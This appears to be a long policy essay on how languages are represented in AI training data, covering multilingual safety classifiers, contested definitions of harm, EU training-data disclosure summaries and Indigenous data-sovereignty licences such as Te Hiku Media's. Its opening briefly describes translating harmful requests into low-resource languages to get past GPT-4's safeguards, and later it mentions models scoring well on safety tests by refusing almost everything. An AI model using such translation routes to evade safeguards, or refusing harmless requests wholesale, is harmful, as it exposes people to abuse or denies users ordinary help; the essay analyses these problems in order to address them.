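Releasing too early and releasing too late harm different people. If a model's safeguards are weak in one language, anyone with a translation program can use that language to get past them, and the victims might live anywhere. In the 2023 study of GPT-4 that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, such translations got past the safeguards 79% of the time. If the developer waits, the harm falls almost entirely on the language's speakers, who go on using a worse model or none. They have usually already waited longer than anyone else, and a developer that hears few complaints from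 them has little reason to hurry.

The wait for a partial repair needn't be long. In the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, the refusal rate was only about 34 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A correction tuned with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language widened the difference to 54.5 points without retraining the model. Nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model, but a developer that can pay to double a language's text can also afford to write the 64 examples.

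### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Almost everyone in any country would want a model to refuse to help with murder, child abuse or fraud. People disagree much more about blasphemy, sexuality and criticism of rulers, but a safety test still has to take some position on those subjects.

SEA-SafeguardBench counts a request as harmful if it encourages something that is taboo "by law or culture" in the writer's country. A request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism in Myanmar is labelled "unsafe", with an annotator's comment that it is obviously harmful. A request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting is also labelled unsafe. A safeguard with a perfect score on this test would therefore block both requests.

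The annotators often disagreed, for example about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Tasawong and colleagues note that insulting the family has legal consequences but criticising it is not illegal. They added a "sensitive" label for requests that might upset some group or on which the annotators had no clear majority, and about 52% of the requests on taboos received it. The share labelled harmful ranged from under 4% for Myanmar to almost 40% for the Philippines, though the requests differed between countries. The 50 annotators were students at leading universities, so even their majority view may not represent the view of their country.

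The scoring then turns this uncertainty back into a yes-or-no judgment by counting sensitive requests as safe but sensitive answers as harmful. A model can therefore be asked an acceptable question about a disputed subject and lose marks for an answer some people dislike.

Commercial safeguards contain similar choices, so a developer who uses one also adopts its maker's definition of harm. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of these safeguards on sentences that the training filters had passed. Of the sentences that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged, 22.8% fell into its "politically sensitive" category. Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, mostly flagged possible intellectual property and privacy problems.

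One way to separate widely shared harms from imposed norms is to ask whether a model's answer would help someone injure another person. Instructions for poisoning a neighbour would, whatever the neighbour's religion. An essay arguing that a king should have less power may anger many readers, but it injures them only if offence counts as injury. The test is harder to apply when speech could set off violence. A rumour about a religious minority might be merely offensive in one country but lead to killings in another, and a developer needs local people to tell it which is likely.

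Explaining a disputed norm is usually better than refusing to discuss it. A model can tell a Thai user that insulting the royal family is a crime and still discuss the arguments about the monarchy. This takes more local knowledge than refusing does, so better representation of Thai in the training data makes the answer safer for the user. Refusing to discuss in Thai what the model discusses freely in English would be worst for Thais who know no English. It would also let a government that already controls much of a language's published text decide what a model may say in that language.

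Some cases can't be settled neutrally. Some believers sincerely regard blasphemy as a serious harm, and a model that discusses it freely doesn't represent their values, but refusing to discuss it would leave out dissenters, who may live in the same town and speak the same language.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer doubles Tamil's share of its training text but has no Tamil-speaking safety reviewers. It can release the model at once, delay the release, or release it with safeguards built for Tamil speakers.

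Singapore, where Tamil is an official language, has built a local safeguard. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that the government's technology agency uses to screen users' requests and models' answers. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, which a small network trained on 26,207 texts uses to estimate whether the text is unsafe. Most of the training texts are comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models, chosen because their judgements best matched those of six people, labelled the training texts. The network trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor.

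The local comments contributed most to the classifier's performance. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The classifier averaged 80.3 when trained only on local comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. On a test in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English with other local languages, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, while the best commercial or open alternative scored 69.6. But in Tamil it scored 66.6, below Google's 73.4. The training set had no purely Tamil text, and adding machine-translated Tamil comments made the results worse.

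Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, instead had language models write and label about 870,000 examples in each of eight languages, covering subjects such as food, festivals and politics. Native speakers checked 3,200 and found 8.2% to be poor, most of those in Burmese. The table shows each safeguard's score on requests from SEA-SafeguardBench, averaged over the benchmark's seven regional languages. The score measures how well the safeguard ranks harmful requests above the rest.

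| Safeguard | General requests | Promoting local taboos |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (approximate) | 58 | 22 |
| LionGuard 2 | 72.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.4 | 44.1 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 93.6 | 61.7 |

LionGuard 2 scored 64.0 on the general requests in Tamil, not much better than guessing, while Llama Guard scored 90.6. A safeguard built for one place can evidently perform poorly on speech and kinds of harm it didn't learn. SEA-Guard did best on taboos, but its makers also wrote the benchmark, so it may partly have learned their definition of harm. They also found in early trials that adding general safety data made it worse on cultural content. A Tamil safeguard from Singapore would also need checking in India and Sri Lanka, where most Tamil speakers live and where the taboos and dangerous rumours are different.

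The effect of a safeguard also depends on how the developer uses it. When Llama Guard blocked suspicious requests to Gemma 3 27B, the share of safe answers rose from 91.5% to 96.8%, but the share of requests that got an answer fell from 79.2% to 61.8%. Some of that fall is desirable, because it includes refusals of harmful requests. When the safeguard instead added a warning for the model to be careful, 94.7% of answers were safe and 69.3% of requests got an answer. It makes sense to block requests about weapons and child abuse, and to use a warning for subjects on which Tamil speakers themselves disagree.

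The developer's old model presumably already answers in Tamil, so the developer should compare the new model with it on existing Tamil tests before release. If serious harms haven't clearly increased, releasing the new model with a general safeguard while hiring Tamil reviewers seems better than waiting. If they have increased, the developer should delay the release and fix them. Delaying without hiring anyone would gain nothing. The case for waiting is stronger for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguard and the developer can't recall the model.

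None of this is expensive by the standards of frontier training. SEA-Guard's reviewers earned $18 an hour, so even at five minutes per example, checking 3,200 examples would cost about $4,800. A developer that says it must choose between serving Tamil speakers and protecting them has probably spent too little on both.

More reviewers won't settle the disputes over norms, though. In the study by Deas and colleagues, the three native speakers agreed no more often than they would have by chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes about their own community, although they mostly agreed on whether a native speaker had written it.

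## What developers disclose about the mix and promise to test

A Tamil speaker choosing between two models can rarely find out how much Tamil text each developer used or how well each model did on tests in Tamil. The European Union now requires developers to describe their training data, including its languages. India has persuaded several companies to promise better testing in neglected languages. So far, neither effort has produced much information that would help a Tamil speaker choose.

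### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act seems to be the only law that deals directly with the language mix, though only in passing. Under Article 53(1)(d), anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of open models, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. They fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summaries are mainly meant to help authors, publishers and other rights holders enforce their rights. But the Commission also hopes that companies building products on a model will use the model's summary to judge how diverse the data is, and make up for gaps that threaten "language and cultural diversity", which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

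Developers use the form's "linguistic characteristics" box to describe which languages the training data covers, focusing on the EU's official ones, but they don't have to give any language's share. Under the Commission's notice, they also don't have to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". For the total amount of text, they tick one of three ranges: less than a billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest.

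Even if a developer volunteered percentages, they might not match the language mix used in training. Under the instructions, developers describe the data after preprocessing but before training, and temperature sampling changes each language's share during training. A small language's reported share could therefore be far below its share in training.

In another box, developers must list the website domains that supplied the most crawled text, up to the top 10% of all the domains they crawled. Smaller companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. This list could be more revealing, because readers could see which Nigerian or Haitian sites were among the larger sources and whether state media were too.

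The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it by demanding corrections and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether developers have filled in the form properly, but not whether a model was trained on particular works.

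### What four developers wrote

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) mentions "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", along with other languages from around the world. For any one language, "substantial" could mean 5% or 0.05%. The summary is more informative about synthetic data. OpenAI says it uses models to generate extra training data in areas where specialised data is scarce, and it lists languages among them. Models therefore probably wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data in smaller languages.

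Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published in July for Claude Opus 5, names seven languages. It gives English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of "comparably lower volumes". Korean has about 80 million speakers and Breton well under half a million, so grouping them gives little idea of how much text there was in either. The summary does show that the training data included some Breton, which isn't an official EU language. Anthropic also says that it "deliberately" included a diverse range of languages.

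Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the languages of the Gemini 3 Pro family include the EU's official ones and are "representative of the internet in general". Taken literally, this would be the most precise of the three statements, because it implies that Google did little or no reweighting. But English's share of Common Crawl is about twice OBDILCI's estimate of its share of the whole web, so it's unclear what Google means by "the internet in general". The summary also covers at least seven other models in the family. Google dates the family's EU release to November 2025 and the first version of the summary to July 2026, although the Commission expects a summary by the day of release.

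SpeakLeash, a much smaller developer, was more specific in its public summary for Bielik, an open Polish model. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that SpeakLeash used an optional comments box to say that its data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which people speak in parts of Poland. A Kashubian speaker can therefore look up those pages and judge their quality, which the Greenlandic case suggests is worth doing.

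Bielik is a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral. Under the Commission's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the text it added. To find out how much Polish text the original model was trained on, a reader would need a summary from Mistral, and in January Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't find one.

### How complete the summaries are

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries. The graders answer up to 242 questions about each summary with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, weight the questions by importance, and convert the result into letter grades. The transparency grade reflects how clear and complete the information is, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find, understand and act on it.

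In January 2026, the researchers found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, they had found 39 and graded 38, as they report in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers thought that about 20 more models should have had a summary but didn't. They found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

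No developer had listed the websites it crawled. The Commission's notice may have encouraged this omission by referring to a summary of the domains in "narrative form", although the form itself calls for a list. OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives only types of site, such as research repositories and "region-specific portals".

The AI Accountability Lab also complains that most developers say they used Common Crawl without saying which crawl. Common Crawl publishes the language totals of its crawls, so a developer could give readers a rough starting point for estimating the language mix just by giving the crawl's date.

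These grades are the Lab's own, not official findings, and they are stricter than the law in one respect because the Lab marks optional boxes as if they were compulsory. They are also a poor guide to what a developer discloses about languages. In January, the Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+, while Microsoft's document, which may not have been meant as an official summary, got a D and an F. Yet their transparency scores were close, at 74.6% and 70.6%, on the part of the form that contains the language box. Most of the 54 questions in that part are not about language.

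*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether each company disclosed the composition of languages in its text data. The average total score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the two scores are only loosely comparable because 55 of the indicators were new.

The 13 companies did worst on five indicators about the training data: its size, languages and domains, whether outsiders can access it, and whether others could replicate it. The average score was 15%, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero. IBM met all five indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met only the one for data size, and Writer, which sells models to businesses, met that one and one other. Only IBM and possibly Writer therefore disclosed their language mix, and neither makes frontier models.

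Wan and colleagues scored models from before the EU duty took effect. But the statements that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since made under the AI Act don't give each language's share of the training data, so they probably wouldn't have earned the point either.

### The New Delhi commitments

A government can also leave the training data alone and ask how well the finished model works in each language. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that AI companies at the summit in February voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's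 *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome ignored many dangers discussed at the summit, from child safety to loss of control. For speakers of neglected languages, the bigger problem is that the testing pledge is vague. News accounts of it mention no list of languages, deadline, minimum score or duty to publish results, so a company could arguably keep its promise by running one more test in Hindi without publishing the score.

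There has been little visible follow-up. In April, NeGD (2026), an Indian government agency for digital services, said the companies had pledged to "develop multilingual and inclusive AI solutions", which is even looser than a promise to test.

In the same month, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, set out what is needed to keep the pledge from becoming a formality. They work for civil society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India. They call the pledge a "massive step forward" but consider the existing tests too weak to support it. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and developers often use translations of English tests. A translated health test, for example, may have few questions about tuberculosis because the disease is much less common in the West than in India.

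Better tests are possible. Bhatia and colleagues point to Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and a non-profit partner developed with Indian community health workers. The workers could tell the test designers which words people use when they ask about health and how long an answer they want.

They also want people independent of the companies to test the models. Some companies give researchers special access to their models, but the companies choose the researchers. Bhatia and colleagues want companies that do their own testing to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities involved what has improved.

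### What outsiders could learn from shares and from results

If developers published each language's share of their training data, Polish speakers could see whether a developer had cut the share of Polish between versions. A company planning a Swahili service could compare models before building on one, which is close to what the Commission had in mind. With figures for dozens of models, researchers could also study how closely a language's share tracks a model's ability and safety in that language. That might help settle how much of the safety gap comes from pretraining.

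But readers can't tell from a language's share of the data how good the text is, how much of it comes from state media, or how much text there is. Amounts are therefore more useful than percentages. Suppose a developer ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and reports that 0.1% of them are Swahili. That is at least 10 billion tokens, or 13 times as much Swahili as there is in the large multilingual corpus behind ATLAS. The developer must have found a lot of new Swahili text, repeated what it had many times, or used machine translation. These would affect the model very differently, and a reader who sees the amount at least knows to ask which it was.

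Test results are closer to what users want to know, which is whether the model works in their language. They also reflect everything the developer did, including post-training, which may matter more than the mix for safety. Outsiders can check them without access to the training data, which they would need to confirm a language's share of the data. Chen and colleagues, for example, could test closed models' local knowledge without knowing any developer's language mix.

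A bad test score doesn't show whether the cause is too little text, poor text or a lack of safety examples. Most languages also have no good tests. For Breton or Kashubian, the developer's statement of how much text it used and where the text came from may be the only evidence for years.

### How much secrecy is justified

Developers have reason to keep some of this secret. They spend a lot of money on computing for trial runs to find a good mix. A competitor who obtained the full recipe, with the shares at every stage of training and the settings of every filter, would save some of that money. The European Commission accepts the argument and says its form protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

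The argument is much weaker for rounded totals. The best shares change with the amount of training text, so a rival couldn't simply copy them, and it would still need the text itself. IBM and several open developers publish their figures without obvious harm, though they may have less to lose than a company whose main business is selling the best model.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from discussing their training data. Naming books or websites could help someone suing a developer, but disclosing that 2% of the text was Polish wouldn't reveal whose work was used. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each language's share in broad bands, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%, and keep the rest confidential. The Commission already uses much wider bands for the total amount of data.

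Companies have even less reason to keep test results secret, since any competitor can run its own tests on a public model. They can reasonably withhold the questions, because published questions tend to end up in training data, but they can still publish the scores.

### How developers could game each figure

A developer could raise a language's reported share without obtaining any new writing in it. It could repeat the same text or use an inaccurate language detector that counts text in other languages. It could also measure the share in tokens, using a tokenizer that splits the language into small pieces, as happened with Odia in Nvidia's translations. Machine translation could raise the share further, whether or not it helped the model.

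A good disclosure rule would require developers to report the amount of distinct text in each language, in words or characters instead of tokens, and how much of it a model had written or translated. Somebody would also have to inspect samples of the data. The AI Office could do this for the EU, though it would need speakers of many languages.

Developers can also inflate test results, most simply by training the model on the test questions or close copies of them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much the tests overlapped with the training data.

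A company can also report an average that hides losses in individual languages, as in the experiments by Dag and colleagues. On safety tests, a model can score well by refusing almost everything. Independent testers can prevent most of these problems by writing new questions with native speakers, keeping the questions private, reporting each language separately, and counting refusals of harmless requests.

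It's harder to stop a company from dropping a language from its official list to avoid tests while its model still answers in that language. The usage statistics promised in New Delhi could help if companies broke them down by language. A regulator could then require tests in every language in which a model has more than, say, a million users, even if the company doesn't list it.

On balance, legal duties should apply mainly to results, because outsiders can check them and they reflect what users experience. Disclosing the amount of text in each language is a useful addition, especially for languages that have no tests, and would require few new procedures in the EU. The Commission has said it will revise the form where necessary, and it could start by changing the language box to require rough amounts.

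## The claims of communities over data in their language

With better disclosure, a Māori speaker could find out how much Māori text a developer had used. Some communities want to decide beforehand whether their language enters a training corpus. They call this claim data sovereignty, a term people also use for the powers of states and sometimes, more loosely, for copyright.

A state claims that its laws govern data held or produced on its territory. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), an article by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes one such definition, which ties data sovereignty to the laws and customs of the country where the information is located. A government could use this power to keep Māori records on New Zealand servers without consulting any Māori people.

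Communities claim authority over their own language and knowledge, wherever the data is held. The main basis for this claim in international law is Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, which recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. The declaration isn't a treaty, so a community can't simply sue a foreign company under it.

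Copyright belongs to an author, or to whoever bought the rights. Husband (2026) reports in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* that AI companies have used well-known Australian and New Zealand songs without permission. Suppose one of those songs contains an old tribal chant. The songwriter could license the recording to an AI company while her tribe objected to any use of the chant, and the government could pass a law overriding both.

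### CARE and guardianship

The best-known statement of Indigenous data sovereignty is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. The drafters were responding to the open-data movement, which wants data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They objected that this approach ignores history and differences in power. LINCS's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, a short guide from a Canadian research project, explains the four letters:

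- Collective benefit: data systems should produce fair outcomes for Indigenous peoples.
- Authority to control: others should recognise Indigenous peoples' rights over their data and strengthen their authority over it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should build respectful relationships and support Indigenous self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern.

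A developer that followed these principles would ask before adding text in a language and could say what the language's speakers got in return. The principles don't specify whom to ask or how much return is enough. The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls them a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. It also calls for applying the principles to data collected in the past. For an AI company, that would mean going back through years of crawled text, which the principles cannot force it to do.

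Māori claims over data in their language start from the idea of a taonga, or treasure. Te Hiku Media endorses the charter of a Māori data sovereignty network, which describes data as a living taonga. In November the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly argued that people should look after such information rather than own it, as Hill (2026) reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*. The Māori word for this guardianship is kaitiakitanga. Guardians answer to the ancestors who passed the treasure down and the descendants who will need it, so they are not free to sell it to anyone as an owner would be.

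Te reo Māori, the Māori language, is described as a taonga (treasure) both of the Māori people and of New Zealand as a whole. Kukutai (2024), a scholar of Indigenous data, writes that New Zealand law recognises it as a taonga belonging to the Māori people. In the New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Maori* (2026), a minister calls it "one of the great taonga of this country". If the language belongs to Māori, the government needs their agreement before bargaining with AI companies over it, but not if it belongs to the country.

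### How Te Hiku built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology developer in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five tribes, or iwi. Since 1990 it has recorded elders in interviews and at community meetings. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of this audio, but transcribing it by hand was very slow, so the staff decided to build software to do it.

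A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and hardly any existed in te reo. *Gramsci's nightmare* (2025), an essay on AI and culture, recounts that Te Hiku asked the public for help and ran a contest to record the most phrases. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku, reports that the campaign produced nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts another 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. Te Hiku credits its success in gathering speech to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster.

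The usual score for a recogniser is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

The error rate of Te Hiku's speech recogniser fell from 27% in the first version to 10% in a later one, which also handles New Zealand English and speakers who switch between English and Māori. The later model has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on Nvidia's blog, reports a similar result of 92% accuracy.

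Duncan and colleagues also wrote their own test, because they thought the standard one, FLEURS, was poor. The Māori part of FLEURS has four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language badly, and 421 different sentences translated from Wikipedia. One translation describes heavy traffic with a word for things that are physically or emotionally heavy. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers and 4,588 different sentences, mostly from natural conversation. Its most important part uses four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home.

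As the recogniser improved on these older speakers, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. Te Hiku accepted this, along with slightly worse results on younger and bilingual speakers, because the community most wanted to restore elders' speech. A company seeking a high FLEURS score would probably have made the opposite choice. Controlling the data therefore also let Te Hiku decide what counted as good Māori.

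### The refusal and the licence

Several companies offered to commercialise the data, and Te Hiku turned them down. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained why in Context's 2023 article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. He thinks the communities that supplied the data should decide who uses it and for what, and that it is up to Māori whether Apple's Siri speaks Māori. Te Hiku also argues that open data mostly helps people who already have computers, money and engineers, and colonisation left Māori with less of all three.

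Te Hiku built its recogniser with Nvidia's free software and received New Zealand government funding, but it won't hand over the recordings.

Outsiders can use some of Te Hiku Media's tools under its Kaitiakitanga License, which treats Te Hiku as the guardian of the data and directs any benefit back to the people it came from. Staff decide on requests for the data itself according to Māori custom. Kukutai reports that developers who connect their software to the tools may not use them for surveillance, tracking or building Māori corpora. The *Kaitiakitanga License* for Te Hiku's transcription service also rules out using the service to build Māori language models. A family can use it to transcribe a grandmother's recordings, but a company can't use it to turn Māori radio into training text, and a Māori researcher from another tribe can't either without permission.

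Under the Rongo version of its licence, which covers its pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media may train its own models on speech that users share, for purposes that fit the licence's values and help the language. It denies this right to others. Users who share speech have at least been told this and know which organisation to complain to, unlike the people whose voices ended up in Whisper's training data.

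### Whisper's 1,381 hours

OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours (about 0.2%) were in Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's language technology project. They asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from that data and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023).

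About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in te reo Māori, so the language's share of Whisper's audio was more than 80 times its speakers' share of the world's population. (OpenAI presumably sorted the audio by machine, so some of those hours may not have been Māori.) Whisper would have satisfied a rule that aimed only for fair shares. But the complaint was about consent, and using more Māori audio without it would have made the complaint worse.

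The objection also depended on disclosure. Te Hiku knew what to object to because OpenAI had published how many hours of audio in each language Whisper was trained on. Māori speakers can't tell from the summary for GPT-6 Astra whether the model was trained on any te reo. Companies that expect protests may well publish less, which is another reason to make disclosure compulsory.

OpenAI could not practically undo Whisper's training on Māori. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user posting as mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori and retrain Whisper without their language. Another user replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual versions, anyone who had downloaded the old ones could have kept using them.

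### An African licence and a planning framework

Te Hiku decides on each request itself. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, designed by the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino for African language data, sets different terms according to where the user is. *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains how it works. The Mozilla Foundation, which had supported the licence's development, commissioned the analysis.

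Users in Africa and in any other country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income can use the data freely if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the community or organisation that supplies the dataset, such as money, computing power, training or a role in developing the product. A company in California, for example, would have to contact the supplier and agree on the benefit before using the data.

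The World Bank's income classes are a crude measure of power. As of April, Chinese AI companies owed nothing under the licence because China wasn't in the high-income group. An American company might also be able to use the data through an office in Kenya. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant of the licence called Esethu that separates Africa from everywhere else. This variant covers Chinese companies, but it also puts a lab in Bolivia in the same category as OpenAI.

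The first dataset under the Nwulite Obodo licence was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the collection chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski treats this as the only significant use so far, though the licence was applied to at least two small collections early this year. One of them, the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026), contains recordings of one man reading in Bulu, a language of Cameroon. Its page also limits the data to research and forbids users from sharing it, which is much stricter than the licence. Anyone who wants to combine dozens of such datasets would have to read the terms of each one.

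The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, released the Minimum Viable Dataset framework this summer to help communities work out what data their language needs. According to CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, a community can check how well AI already represents its language, choose a goal, and plan the data, consent and governance that the goal requires. The goal might be making the language searchable, building a translation tool, or supporting more advanced AI.

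The framework is valuable because it separates decisions that people often treat as one. A community might want a spelling checker and a translation tool but not a chatbot that retells its sacred stories. Unlike a licence, the framework gives nobody a right to stop anything. CODI is still turning it into a toolkit, so it's too early to know whether communities will find it useful.

### What can stop a crawler

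Licences of this kind work mainly as contracts, and a contract binds only those who accept it. Te Hiku can hold a developer to the terms it accepted when it signed up for the tools, but it has a much weaker case against a company that finds copies of the recordings on another website. A breach is also hard to prove when the company doesn't list its sources, and suing abroad costs more than most language communities have. Tarkowski doubts whether small communities can enforce benefit-sharing, since they would have to monitor how others use their data.

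Contracts can also work against communities. A broadcaster that uploads a video to one of Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, a right that may cover training models. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* describes this as ceding rights to the data. Te Hiku built its own platform for Māori audio and video partly for this reason.

Copyright binds people outside the community, but it protects only particular recordings and texts. Nobody can hold copyright in a language's grammar or vocabulary, and a traditional story may have no identifiable author or be too old for protection. Copyright belongs to whoever made or bought the work, which may be a foreign missionary society or a state broadcaster. Courts haven't settled how far copyright restricts training. In 2025, US judges disagreed about when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, an exception that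 allows some copying without permission.

A site owner can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the addresses that crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore it, but the EU's AI Act gives such requests some force by requiring developers to have a policy for respecting machine-readable opt-outs by copyright holders. The file does not affect text that crawlers have already copied, or copies elsewhere.

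The more widely a community shares its language online, the more of it crawlers can reach. The surest protection is to keep an archive offline or behind a login. Te Hiku can do this only to a limited extent, because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North and need the internet to hear the recordings. The broadcaster warns that people who hide knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own descendants.

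The tools communities can use to control data in their language protect an archive much better than the language as a whole. Tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not beyond them. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, told Context that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for data or let them see what was collected.

### When refusal costs speakers something

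People who refuse to share data in their language may keep it out of products they want. The University of Auckland's *Hey, Siri* (2022) describes poor support for te reo Māori in voice technology as a bias against te reo speakers. New Zealand wants a million people to have basic te reo by 2040, and learners who can't use the language on their phones will use English. Jones agrees that generative AI can help revive Indigenous languages. If safety also improves as a model learns more of a language, withholding text could leave speakers with a less safe model.

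Te Hiku's refusal to share its archive hasn't kept te reo Māori out of AI models, at least in text. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) reports that ChatGPT writes the language fluently, in the standard form that people learn at school and hear on national television, so OpenAI evidently found enough text elsewhere.

By withholding the archive, Te Hiku barely changes the language's share of training data. At 150 words a minute, 3,900 hours of speech comes to about 35 million words. Even at two tokens per word, that is less than a tenth of the Swahili in the corpus behind ATLAS. *Gramsci's nightmare* suggests that the collection is probably too small to train a large language model. However, Te Hiku is withholding speech that is almost impossible to find elsewhere, including regional idioms and the voices of people who grew up before English dominated.

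Refusal therefore does narrower harm than critics suggest, but the harm is still real. If companies have only schoolbook Māori to train on, millions of chatbot answers may make it even more dominant, and the regional speech that Te Hiku wants to save may fade faster. Outsiders may also fill the gap with bad data, as happened with FLEURS.

Te Hiku has responded by building its own tools, which is becoming easier for speech. IEEE Spectrum's article describes a synthetic voice that the researchers Keegan and Eng made from less than eight hours of good recordings, when developers usually want hundreds. The voice runs offline and had a word error rate of 6.78%. Keegan told the Waikato Herald that tools for particular dialects preserve a richness that a single standard form loses.

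A chatbot that can explain a tax form or a diagnosis is much harder to build, and no community of this size has the text or money to train one from scratch. Most communities also lack Te Hiku's archive, engineers and state funding. For them, refusing the large companies may mean having no tools for years, so waiting for a local alternative makes sense only if somebody is building one. Tarkowski reports the opposite danger, that commercial products reach African users so quickly that local ones never find a market.

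One strong argument for refusing is that a community can reverse the decision. Te Hiku could license its recordings next year, but it couldn't remove them from a model that thousands of people had downloaded. When the terms on offer are poor and likely to improve, waiting can be reasonable even for people who eventually want their language in the model.

### Who can refuse for a language

A language has no single owner. Te reo Māori is an official language of New Zealand, many people who aren't Māori are learning it, and anyone may write a blog in it. If a blogger wants AI companies to use their posts, it's hard to see why a radio station or a tribe should be able to forbid it.

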